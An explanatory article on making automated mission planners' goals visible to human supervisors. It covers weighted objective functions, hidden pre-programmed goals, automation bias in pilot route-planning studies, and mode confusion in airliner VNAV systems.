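# Making an automated mission planner's goals visible to its human supervisor

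## What an automated mission planner is told to achieve

An automated mission planner is software that turns goals and constraints into tasks, routes and timings for one or more vehicles. Engineers build such planners for uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that search an area, inspect infrastructure or gather military intelligence. A human supervisor, usually called the operator in experiments, gives the planner its goals, reviews its plans and can override them. The planner generates candidate plans, scores each one with a formula and proposes the plan with the best score.

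The designers set much of that formula, including which quantities count and by how much, before the supervisor gives any instructions. A plan may therefore serve goals that the supervisor never stated and may not know about. Nobody notices these goals when they suit the mission, but when they don't, the supervisor sees a route that looks odd or one that looks fine but has problems. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried several ways of showing a planner's goals to the person who has to approve its plans.

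The purposes of a reconnaissance mission can conflict. In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006) designed displays for supervisors of automated US Navy planners, which would send mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles to gather intelligence in coastal regions. They identified three purposes for such a mission: collecting intelligence, preserving the vehicles and keeping the mission secret. Collecting intelligence generally means sending vehicles towards the enemy, while the other two purposes favour keeping them away. A typical request in their account is for pictures of five targets, without damage to the vehicle.

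In this arrangement, the supervisor specifies the goals and constraints and reviews, approves or overrides what the planner proposes. More recent designs also leave the goals and constraints to a person. Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, developed an interface for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit. They expect people to keep defining mission objectives and setting priorities however automated the planning becomes.

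### The formula behind a plan

"Photograph these five targets and bring the vehicle back" is an instruction that a human crew could follow. A planner needs numbers, and designers commonly supply them in this form:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, q_i(p), \quad \text{where } p \text{ must meet every constraint}$$

Here $p$ is a candidate plan. Each $q_i$ is a quantity measured for that plan, such as the number of targets photographed, the fuel burned or the minutes spent within range of enemy sensors. Each weight $w_i$ sets how much that quantity counts, and is negative for things the planner should avoid. The sum is called the objective function. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score, such as landing with fuel in reserve. The planner discards plans that break a constraint and ranks the rest by score.

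A weight sets how much of one goal the planner will trade for another. If a photograph earns 10 points and each percentage point of fuel used subtracts 0.1, one extra photograph is worth a full tank of fuel, which the designer may not have intended. No number of extra photographs makes up for breaking a constraint.

Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, give a published case. Their drone has to reach a target area quickly without enemy detection, and they evaluate its path with

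$$F = \alpha_1 C_1 + \alpha_2 C_2 + \dots + \alpha_M C_M$$

where each $C$ is a cost and each $\alpha$ its coefficient. These are costs, so a lower total is better, but otherwise this is the same formula with the signs reversed. Fu and Yang mention path length, altitude, threats and physical limitations as things one could include, and keep two of them, path length and threats. Limits on speed and acceleration come in separately, as constraints.

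The threat cost shows how much a designer can decide within a single term. The designer chooses a safety distance around each threat. A waypoint beyond that distance adds nothing to the cost. A waypoint inside it adds the difference between the safety distance and the actual distance, so the cost rises as the drone gets closer, and a waypoint exactly on top of the threat adds a fixed penalty. The formula therefore treats a drone that passes just outside the safety distance as perfectly safe.

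For city flights, *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (2024) separates the traffic laws that a drone ought to obey from the quantities that its planner should optimise: risk of injury to residents, noise, disturbance from radio signals and energy use. Its injury map gives lower risk values to the space over buildings and water, on the assumption that a malfunctioning drone is less likely to hurt anyone there. That assumption seems reasonable, but a supervisor who watched the drones keep flying over rooftops would struggle to guess the reason from the flight path.

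Moving a quantity from the score to a constraint can change a planner's behaviour a great deal. The planner in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) can use either of two objectives. The first maximises the probability the planner collects within an energy limit. With a single drone, raising that limit from 0.8 to 1.0 of the available energy left the score at 79.52, because the battery was no longer the limiting factor. The second objective minimises travel while requiring a minimum level of coverage. With that minimum set at 0.1, the planner satisfied its formula exactly by planning the least flying that met the minimum. It used up each plan almost at once and had to make another. It reached the ceiling of 64 replans with every fleet size and got the worst scores in the comparison, with the aircraft circling ground that took little travel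 to reach.

How designers combine the quantities also matters. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026) compares several scoring rules for drones that scout ahead of an uncrewed ground vehicle. Every rule used the same information about what was still uncertain, which areas mattered to the vehicle's route and where the vehicle would be exposed to threats. Adding the quantities together spread the drones' effort too widely and produced the highest mission cost and the lowest coverage of the route corridor. A "gated" rule, which tied the scouting to the vehicle's current route, had the lowest mission cost. A third rule, which scaled uncertainty by the corridor's priority, did better than the gated rule on exposure to threats. The best rule therefore depends on how much designers value each outcome, which the scoring rule was supposed to settle.

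### Who picks the weights

According to Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, the objective functions used in path planning and task allocation typically contain only variables that designers chose beforehand, with fixed weights. Their own test bed, in which one person supervised several uncrewed vehicles from a simulated command centre, originally worked this way. Its planner maximised the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and minimised switching times. They do not list fuel among the terms of that original function, but they added it in a later version that let the operator change the weights.

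Values of this kind are defaults, which the software uses unless someone changes them. The easiest default to overlook is zero. A quantity with a weight of zero has no effect on any score, so the planner ranks plans as it would if that quantity had been left out.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how designers commonly assign points and penalties to events, run the system, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. They regard this process as half blind because the designer sees only some of the possible weightings, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one available. Doubling a weight also need not double the thing it rewards. And the designer has to guess the preferences of whoever is entitled to decide, which in their example of a water reservoir may be a government.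 A designer who sets the weights of a reconnaissance planner is in much the same position with respect to the commander who will use it.

There is still a case for the weighted sum, because a planner that proposes one plan needs some way to rank the candidates. Hayes and colleagues accept that conventional optimisation works when people can express their preferences as a linear combination, but they object that people often can't, or that their real preferences aren't linear.

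### Explicit, implicit and pre-programmed goals

Linegang and colleagues sort the goals in play on a mission into three kinds, and later sections use their terms.

- An explicit goal is one that the supervisor has stated to the planner. Their example is to identify threats in a region.
- An implicit goal is one that the supervisor holds but has not stated, such as not alerting the enemy.
- A pre-programmed goal is one that the designers built into the planner, whether or not the supervisor knows of it. Their example is to minimise fuel consumption.

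A single aim can belong to two of these kinds at once. On a long flight with little fuel to spare, the supervisor also wants to save fuel, without having said so, and the planner's built-in goal does what the supervisor would have asked for. The difficulty starts when the two don't match. The supervisor then judges a plan by the explicit and implicit goals together, while the planner optimises the explicit and pre-programmed ones. (Linegang and colleagues turn this mismatch into a feedback model of how the two come into conflict.)

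Even careful people leave some goals implicit. Someone who sends an experienced crew to photograph five targets feels no need to add that they should try not to be seen. Other goals are hard to put into a formula even for someone who tries. According to Clare and colleagues, the developers of a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network argued that people's evaluations are probably nonlinear and that the algorithm lacks some of the information needed to reproduce them.

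When a supervisor is asked to approve a plan, they need to have the planner's pre-programmed goals in mind and know how much weight each one has. They may not, even if they have read a manual that lists every goal.

### Two routes to the same five targets

In a hypothetical example, a planner has found two routes, A and B, for photographing all five targets. Each photograph is worth 10 points. The planner deducts 0.1 point for every percentage point of fuel burned and nothing for time spent in enemy sensor range. The supervisor would use the same scoring but also deduct 0.5 point for every minute of exposure, and she has not told the planner this.

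| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets photographed | 5 | 5 |
| Fuel burned | 60% | 80% |
| Time in enemy sensor range | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Score by the planner's formula | 50 − 6 = **44** | 50 − 8 = **42** |
| Score by the supervisor's priorities | 50 − 6 − 5 = **39** | 50 − 8 − 0 = **42** |

The planner proposes A, and the supervisor, if she could see both routes scored her way, would take B.

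The better route depends on how much the supervisor cares about exposure. If she deducts $w$ points per minute of exposure, route A scores $44 - 10w$ and route B stays at 42, so the two tie at $w = 0.2$, with A better below that and B better above it. The photographs don't affect this threshold because both routes take all five and earn the same 50 points, but the fuel weight does. If the planner deducts $f$ points per percentage point of fuel, A is better whenever $60f + 10w < 80f$, or $w < 2f$. Raising $f$ from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the threshold to 0.6, and A would be the right choice even for this supervisor. She therefore needs to know both how much she values secrecy and how the planner weights fuel.

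The supervisor's screen accurately shows route A on a map, the five targets it covers, the timings and perhaps the total of 44. But any exposure weight from zero to just under 0.2 produces the same route, so she can't tell from the route whether the planner gave secrecy a little weight or none.

The total score is not much help either. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot's software uses a single score, the explanation for not swerving is that swerving would have reduced the score by 3.451. If it keeps its objectives separate, the explanation can be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The second explanation helps the owner see whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or estimated it correctly but avoided a risk the owner would have accepted. Similarly, a supervisor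 may object to route A because the map of enemy sensors is out of date or because an objective has a weight of zero, and these problems need different fixes.

She could also leave the weights unchanged and add a constraint that no route may enter sensor range, which would rule out A. But if one of the five targets lay within sensor range, no plan could photograph all five, even if reaching the last one required only a few seconds within range.

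Adding up weighted costs can also rule out a plan that the supervisor would want. Suppose a route C photographs the same five targets, burns 72% of the fuel and spends 6 minutes in sensor range. It uses less fuel than B and has less exposure than A, so a supervisor might well want it as a compromise. But a weighted sum never selects it. To beat B, route C needs an exposure weight below about 1.3 times the fuel weight, and to beat A it needs one above 3 times the fuel weight, so a supervisor who could adjust both weights still could not make the planner choose C. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) warns that adjusting the weights of a sum, a common technique in robotics, may fail to find all the relevant trade-offs even in simple problems. The paper proposes scoring a plan by its largest weighted cost instead.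 With a fuel weight of 0.1 and an exposure weight of 1, the largest cost is 10 for A, 8 for B and 7.2 for C, so C wins. In the paper's simulations, this method found a wider range of trade-offs than the sum did.

Some planners keep different people's interests separate. *A Novel Immune Algorithm for Multiparty Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) scores a drone's path separately for an "efficiency" decision maker and a "safety" decision maker. The efficiency scores cover path length, energy use, changes of height and distance from planned hover points. The safety scores cover the risks the flight poses to third parties, including their property. Routes A and B would look quite different to the two decision makers, who could both see why from the separate scores.

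### Modes, situation awareness and transparency

The two-route example kept the weights fixed, but they may change during a real mission. *MOAR Planner* (2026), which concerns drones that inspect infrastructure, notes that the objective typically varies during an inspection. Some strategies in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* also switch between maximising probability and minimising travel partway through the search.

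A planner that does this has changed mode. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, in work for NASA, define a mode as a system's "manner of behavior". A machine can be in only one mode at a time, but a complex system has several components, each with its own modes, so its status is the list of all its active modes. For a mission planner, a mode is a state with its own behaviour, goals and priorities.

A mode can stay active long after the person in charge has forgotten about it. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then used the accelerator to drive at 60 for about ten miles. No indicator showed that the cruise control was still engaged. When he let the car slow down on an exit ramp, it dropped just below 40 and the cruise control cut in. He lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection,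 which happened to be empty.

At that moment he lacked what is usually called situation awareness. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor looking at route A can easily reach the first level, because the route is drawn on the map. The second level would require realising that the route crosses sensor range because the planner has no penalty for exposure. The third would require expecting the planner to do the same the next time it replans.

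Transparency is the degree to which an interface lets a person see what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A National Academies committee divides it into display transparency, which helps people understand the system's actions in real time, and explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. The committee expects people to depend mainly on the display when time is short. It found that researchers generally agree a system's purpose or goals should be visible, but the studies it reviewed varied widely in the kinds of information they showed.

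Goal transparency is a narrower property: showing the goals, priorities and constraints that produce the planner's behaviour. For route A, one extra line on the screen could be enough: "Fuel: 0.1 point per percentage point; exposure: not counted."

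## Why supervisors miss the goals a planner follows

Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch between the supervisor's goals and the planner's to grow during the flight, even though the supervisor who approved route A can watch the aircraft enter enemy sensor range and might expect to notice the problem then. They model the supervisor and the planner as parts of one feedback loop, in which both monitor the same events but assess differently whether the plan is working.

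### Two measures of error

A thermostat is a simple feedback loop. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and runs the heating until the difference disappears. Engineers call that difference the error. In a supervised mission, two parties measure the error, and they use different settings:

1. The supervisor states goals and constraints.
2. The planner works out a set of actions and, unless the supervisor intervenes, carries them out.
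3. The supervisor and the planner both monitor what happens.
4. Each compares the results with a different set of goals, hers including the implicit ones and the planner's including the pre-programmed ones. If either finds a large enough error, the plan needs to change.

Linegang and colleagues trace the trouble to the first step, so the two sets of goals differ before the first plan appears.

The two-route example shows how the gap can grow. Suppose the aircraft is flying route A and meets a headwind that would raise the fuel burned from 60% to 66%. The planner finds a shortcut that keeps the fuel burned to 62% but adds 4 minutes in sensor range.

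| | Stay on route A | Take the short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 66% | 62% |
| Time in enemy sensor range | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Score by the planner's formula | **43.4** | **43.8** |
| Score by the supervisor's priorities | **38.4** | **36.8** |

The short cut corrects the planner's own error and gains 0.4 point by its formula, but it loses 1.6 points by the supervisor's priorities. The two scores were 5 points apart when she approved route A and are 7 points apart after the short cut.

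If the short cut had also avoided some of the sensors, the gap between the two scores would have shrunk. But a planner that keeps looking for ways to save fuel will accept any amount of exposure in return, because exposure doesn't lower its score. Over many corrections, the plan is therefore likely to get worse by the supervisor's score. Linegang and colleagues present the gap's growth as a general consequence of their model and did not measure it in an experiment.

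The supervisor sees the aircraft turn towards the enemy for no reason she recognises. She may suspect a software fault or an outdated map of the sensors. If she overrides the turn without adding a goal or constraint about exposure, the planner may well propose a similar turn the next time it replans.

### Displays built from what experts ask for

Linegang and colleagues think that designing a supervisor's display by asking experienced operators what they need to see would probably make the mismatch worse. Experts would ask mainly for information about their explicit goals, and perhaps their implicit ones. They would be unlikely to ask about the pre-programmed goals, which they already think about least. The resulting display could be excellent for monitoring the targets but not show why the planner ranks one route above another.

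Linegang and colleagues proposed maps (described in a later section) that show what matters to the planner as well as what matters to its user. They did not compare operators using such a map with operators using a display built from experts' requests, so it is still only a prediction that displays built from those requests do harm.

*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) gives some indirect support for Linegang's point. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems and concluded that current interfaces don't meet the needs of today's tasks, let alone those of a future supervisor of several vehicles. They asked the experts what they expected of future automation but avoided relying on their display preferences, because their own earlier research had found that experts' intuitions about displays were limited. Their reason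 differs from Linegang's in that an expert may know what information she wants and still misjudge which format will help her use it.

### What the Navy's experts reported

The model grew out of experience with Intelligent Autonomy, a US Navy programme that developed software to allocate tasks, plan paths and coordinate uncrewed vehicles. Linegang and colleagues draw on a 2005 programme review by Billman, Cristina, Balmer and Warner. Experienced operators sometimes questioned the plans and the vehicles' behaviour. They had trouble specifying a mission in the form the software required and understanding how and why it generated its plans.

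Difficulty specifying a mission is an input problem, but it can also result in hidden goals. An operator who can't find a way to enter "stay out of sight" will leave that goal unstated, even if she knows the planner needs it.

The Navy's experts noticed that something was wrong with some of the plans. Clare and colleagues report that participants in other experiments also complained that the plans didn't match their own goals. People can sense a mismatch without knowing which goal causes it. They can also fail to notice it, which is more dangerous when their approval is the last check. Linegang and colleagues give no figures for how often either happened in the Navy programme.

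### Plans list actions and leave out reasons

In a human team, people usually learn how a plan serves its goals by talking to each other and training together. Linegang and colleagues point out that conventional displays can therefore focus on the surroundings and the actions. When an automated planner replaces the people who drew up the plan, the supervisor still gets the list of actions but no longer learns from those people how the actions serve the goals.

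NASA encountered this problem with MAPGEN, a planner that helped staff on Earth schedule each Martian day for the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan describe it in the proceedings of Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005). Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its capacity would go to waste. Staff had 19.5 hours to analyse the previous day's data, agree on a plan and prepare the commands. The operator responsible for the plan had to defend it at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists.

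MAPGEN could produce a complete plan by itself, with close to the optimal number of observations, but users rarely asked for one. In early tests, operators found fully automatic plans too difficult to analyse in the time available. The plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting, and they often failed to meet preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time and understand each partial plan before continuing.

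Explanations might have helped, and MAPGEN offered one kind. When requirements could not all be satisfied, it could show a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Operators found this useful when editing constraints, but during planning the set could contain hundreds of them, and only the developers used it, for debugging. The developers later compressed these lists, typically to about a tenth of their length, which could still leave dozens of items for an operator in a hurry to read.

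Many of the constraints came from choices that served no particular goal. For example, a rover must not move its arm while driving, so the planner has to put one activity before the other. It may choose the order arbitrarily and then enforce it while planning everything else. When an operator asks why an observation can't move to noon, the cause may be one of these arbitrary choices, which have no scientific reason behind them.

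Other goals stayed implicit because scientists had no way to enter them in the software. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they could not ask for the widest spacing possible. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but not ask for it as near to 12:00 as possible.

MAPGEN also had a pre-programmed goal of keeping each revised plan close to the previous version, so that its changes would seem natural and the operators' edits would survive where possible. Users still wanted to be able to specify parts of the plan that the software must not change.

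This evidence comes from the developers' own observations, which don't include a count of the operators who had each difficulty. Still, it suggests that access to the planner's reasons is of little use when operators have no time to read them.

### Tactical aims and numerical weights

Even a short list of weights can be hard to interpret. Clare and colleagues describe a study by Hanson and colleagues of operators working with an algorithm that scheduled several uncrewed aircraft. The operators wanted to know more about why the algorithm made certain recommendations. They tended to think more about overall goals and tactical objectives than about numerical optimisation.

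Suppose a commander wants the aircraft to stay hidden until it has photographed the last target, after which detection matters little. A formula that deducts 0.5 point for every minute in sensor range can't express this, because it deducts the same amount before and after the last photograph. If the screen displays "exposure: 0.5 point per minute", the commander can see that the planner penalizes exposure and may assume that it does so in the way he intended.

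Hanson and colleagues argued that letting operators communicate tactical goals to the algorithm would increase their trust and produce solutions closer to what they wanted. In a six-person study by Forest and colleagues, participants also chose plans according to their own tolerance for risk, although the instructions emphasised target value and mission time. These findings make it doubtful that printing the formula on the screen would be enough, though neither shows how often an operator misreads the goals behind a particular plan.

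### How a recommendation changes the search

A supervisor who doesn't know the planner's goals could partly compensate by looking for better plans herself, but a recommendation on the screen may make her less likely to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over one's own checks or contrary evidence. Clare and colleagues say this bias can arise when people don't understand how automation reached a solution or can't tell whether the solution is optimal, especially under time pressure.

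Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how recommendations affect people's planning. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to change an aircraft's route because of bad weather. The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
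- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer also proposed a route at the start of each case, with no turbulence and no precipitation as its default limits. The pilot could still use both of the other tools.

Each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the first, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route kept fairly close to the storms to save fuel. In each group that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots chose that one. Of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own, only two drew the same route, and six stayed farther north.

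Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable and attributed the difference to how the pilots worked. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg on an enlarged map. At one point the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

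The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was harder. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap between the storms as clear air. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a western route that was much better and less dangerous.

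One of the ten sketchers chose the poor eastern route, as did three of the ten pilots who could request routes and four of the ten who received it automatically. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. A Fisher exact test comparing one in ten with four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30. The evidence for an effect comes more from the first case, where the difference in routes was statistically significant, and from what the pilots said as they worked.

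Nine of the ten pilots who received the computer's suggestion explored more than one class of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots who could request routes. Several of the ten rejected a western route after finding moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then chose the eastern route the computer had suggested, without examining the storms around it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

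Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because telling people to explore more alternatives wouldn't have helped those who had already done so. They suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm so that the pilot would have to compare them, but warned that people might fixate on those routes and overlook a better one.

The experimenters had told the pilots in the automatic group that the suggestion assumed no turbulence and no precipitation. These pilots knew the main limits behind the route, but some still chose badly. They needed a reminder that the software did not account for the chance of a wrong forecast. A display of the planner's goals would have helped them only if it showed that the planner assumed the forecast was correct.

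Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported on the 30 pilots and on 27 airline dispatchers who had used the same three designs. They found that an early suggestion from the computer can affect both how people assess the situation and how they evaluate the alternatives. This is a problem wherever a person's independent judgement is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

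### Consent under time pressure

Designers often address such mistakes by requiring approval. Under management by consent, automation may propose an action but cannot carry it out until a person agrees. This safeguard works only if the person understands what they are agreeing to.

Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions and permissions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance itself contained incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation implemented it inappropriately. For example, a controller might ask for a descent that the pilot found acceptable, but the flight computer might start it too late.

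The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so did not stop the proposed actions. They did especially badly when the conflict lay in how the automation implemented the clearance. This fits the model of Linegang and colleagues fairly well, since a person can know what they asked for without knowing how the automation will do it.

Pilots also missed more conflicts when they were short of time, which suggests that workload is part of the explanation. They must have known enough to recognise at least some of the conflicts they missed, since they caught more when they had longer to look. A new display of goals might help supervisors check for those conflicts more quickly, but extra time might help just as much.

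### When knowing the goals would not have helped

Ignorance of the planner's goals is at least part of the cause of a bad approval if the supervisor would have decided differently with a correct list of those goals and their weights. Several of the failures above don't pass this test, and the two remaining flight-planning cases show how different the causes can be.

In the second case, pilots could go north or south of a storm. The southern route looked attractive on the weather map but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers chose it, which added about 3% to fuel use and 8 minutes to the flight. The sketchers drew their own routes, so a planner's hidden goals can't explain this choice. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display, so they lacked data that was available on another screen. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. The software helped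 pilots avoid an inefficient route here, although it could lead them to a dangerous one in another case.

The fourth case was a disagreement about values. A northern route around an isolated storm near Dallas saved 368 pounds of fuel and 3 minutes compared with a southern one, but the storm was moving slowly north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route for the extra safety. Some had compared both routes carefully and knew what they were giving up. Telling them that the computer preferred the shortest route would not have changed their minds, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say which pilots were right.

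The third case is harder to classify because it has two plausible explanations. The algorithm may have been poor, since a planner that accounted for uncertain forecasts would probably not have proposed the eastern route. Or the pilots may have held an implicit goal, to keep a safe margin in case the forecast was wrong, and the planner gave this goal a weight of zero. Under the second explanation, the case supports the model. The first problem calls for software that handles weather better, and the second for a line on the display that reads "forecast errors: not considered".

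Designers can write such a line only if they know what they have left out. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, writing in the same 2005 proceedings as the account of MAPGEN, note that modellers may forget a feature of a problem because it is so specialised, and remember it only when they see a "solution" that violates it. Other features may be impossible to represent in the software, or too specific to be worth representing. A complete list of the planner's goals would not reveal an omission that nobody has thought of. The supervisor has to notice it from the plan itself, and then needs a way to add a constraint and ask for another plan.

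Westin (2017), writing about air traffic control in *Strategic Conformance*, suggests that operators may struggle to understand a system because its reasoning is both hidden from them and different from their own, and that they may then reject good advice. The project Westin describes started from the hypothesis that controllers would be more willing to accept automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft in their own preferred style. If this hypothesis is right, making an unfamiliar planner's goals visible would tell a supervisor why she disagrees with it but might not make her more willing to accept its plans.

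To test the model directly, experimenters could ask supervisors to list the planner's goals in order of priority, then compare their answers with the actual objective function. They could give half the supervisors the correct list before asking everyone to approve or reject a set of plans, some of them flawed. Layton and colleagues came close when they told one group of pilots the limits behind the computer's suggestion, but they did not vary that information separately or ask the pilots to state the planner's goals. Their results therefore can't show how many poor choices a better account of those goals would have prevented.

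## How mode confusion hides the goal that is active

A supervisor who has learned all of a planner's goals and weights can still be wrong about them later in the flight, because the software may have changed mode. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode is active or about what that mode does. Users often discover it through an automation surprise, in which the automation works as designed but not as they expected.

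Most of the evidence comes from airliners. Since the early 1980s, their pilots have supervised a vertical navigation function, VNAV, which resembles a small mission planner. The pilots enter a flight plan with altitude and speed limits, and VNAV works out how to climb and descend within them. It also changes its priorities during the flight, often without any action by the pilots.

### One button, six kinds of descent

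*A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) examines a NASA research version of VNAV that is representative of those on Airbus aircraft and modern Boeings. Once a pilot presses the VNAV button, the software chooses an altitude target, a speed target and how to use pitch (the angle of the nose) and engine thrust to reach them.

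The software is easy to follow in climb and cruise because it has only one way of climbing and one way of flying level. Descent is more complicated because the same button can produce any of six behaviours. For descent, the software computes an optimum path, a line fixed in space from cruising altitude to the runway, which saves fuel and time within the flight plan's limits. The behaviour the button produces depends mainly on where the aircraft is relative to that line.

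| Situation | What VNAV does | Label on the display |
|---|---|---|
| On the path | Follows the path | IDLE THRUST / PATH or THRUST / PATH |
| Descent began late, so the aircraft is above the path | Descends with the engines idling until it rejoins the path | PITCH / IDLE THRUST |
| Descent began early, so the aircraft is below the path | Descends, usually at a fixed rate, until it meets the path | THRUST / VS or PITCH / IDLE THRUST |
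| At an altitude limit | Flies level | THRUST / HOLD |
| Speed needs protection | Gives up the path and controls speed | PITCH / IDLE THRUST |
| In a holding pattern | Descends to its target altitude and holds until the pilot ends the pattern | THRUST / VS |

The labels appear on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on the pilot's main display. In this version, the first half of each label shows what is controlling speed and the second half shows what is controlling altitude. "PITCH / IDLE THRUST" therefore describes the controls accurately in three of the six cases, but the aircraft's goal may be to get down to the path, wait to meet it or abandon it. To tell which, the pilot has to check the aircraft's position and speed against memorised rules.

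The targets are just as hard to guess. An earlier study of the software by Sherry and Polson found that a typical VNAV function selects from 16 possible altitude targets and 26 possible speed targets, though its logic allows only some of the 416 pairs. The altitude target is nearly always the one the pilot has set on the control panel, and the others cover rare cases. For example, VNAV may level off at 10,000 feet during a descent to slow the aircraft to the 250-knot limit that applies below that altitude. If the pilot sets an altitude below the aircraft during a climb, the aircraft levels off immediately.

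Airlines responded to this complexity by teaching only the basic features. According to Sherry and colleagues, the airlines effectively relied on pilots to discover the rest and tell each other about it.

When an air traffic controller asks for a quicker descent, the pilot extends the airbrakes, panels that add drag. In many kinds of descent, the extra drag would bring the aircraft down faster. But pilots discovered that if VNAV is following its path, the aircraft stays on that path and its rate of descent doesn't change. The drag instead slows the aircraft or causes the engines to add thrust. Some pilots described this behaviour as "vertical speed mode", which is a fair approximation but doesn't convey that the goal is to follow a line in space.

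### What a tailwind does to VNAV's priorities

Pilots can cope with six behaviours if they choose between them, but VNAV makes many of the switches itself. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, tested one of these unannounced transitions on eight airline pilots in a simulator.

The aircraft began at high altitude, with VNAV on and several altitude limits in its flight plan. Soon after it started down, it met a tailwind that the flight plan had not allowed for. A tailwind leaves less time to descend before the next waypoint. For example, suppose an aircraft is at 17,000 feet, 20 nautical miles from a waypoint that it must cross at 11,000 feet. At 400 knots over the ground, it will arrive in 3 minutes, so it must descend at 2,000 feet per minute. Adding a 40-knot tailwind cuts the time to about 2 minutes 44 seconds and raises the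 required rate to 2,200 feet per minute.

To stay on the path, VNAV lowers the nose. The engines are already idling, so thrust can't be reduced further and the aircraft speeds up. In Vakil's simulator, the software switched from path mode to speed mode when the speed was 10 knots off target. (Sherry and colleagues give 20 knots above the path speed as the typical threshold on airliners.) VNAV then held the speed, and the aircraft drifted off the path. If the aircraft in the example went back to descending at 2,000 feet per minute for the whole leg, it would cross the waypoint about 550 feet too high.

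The software had been allowing some error in speed to keep the aircraft on its path, but it was now holding speed even if the aircraft left the path. The pilot still had good reason to expect the aircraft to cross at the right height, because VNAV was on and the altitude limit was still in the flight plan.

The transition was silent in that the pilots did nothing to cause it and nothing called their attention to it, but the displays did show signs of it. The text on the annunciator changed, and the green arc on the map, which marks where the aircraft will reach its selected altitude, moved beyond the waypoint. The speed display showed the speed rising but did not mark the threshold at which the mode would change. A pilot could have worked out what was happening from these signs, but none of the eight remarked on the increasing wind. Vakil's experimental display, which drew the vertical path,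 made little difference in this case. Pilots who had it reacted 4.7 seconds sooner on average, but with only seven usable timings, that could easily be chance.

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, divide mode changes into three kinds. A commanded change happens as soon as the pilot selects it. An armed change is requested in advance and takes effect when some condition is met, such as intercepting the radio beam that leads to the runway. An uncommanded change happens without any request, usually to keep the aircraft within safe limits or because something has failed. The switch from path to speed was uncommanded, which is the kind a supervisor is least likely to remember because they didn't decide to make it.

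### How often pilots are surprised

The best-known survey is Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. He asked pilots whether the 757's automation still did things that surprised them. Vakil and Hansman report that 166 pilots answered in the first round and 133 in a second round a year later, when more than half were still encountering surprises. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) summarises the results as 55% agreement among almost 300 pilots. About 30% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. The two rounds add up to 299 responses, so "almost 300 pilots" probably counts some people twice.

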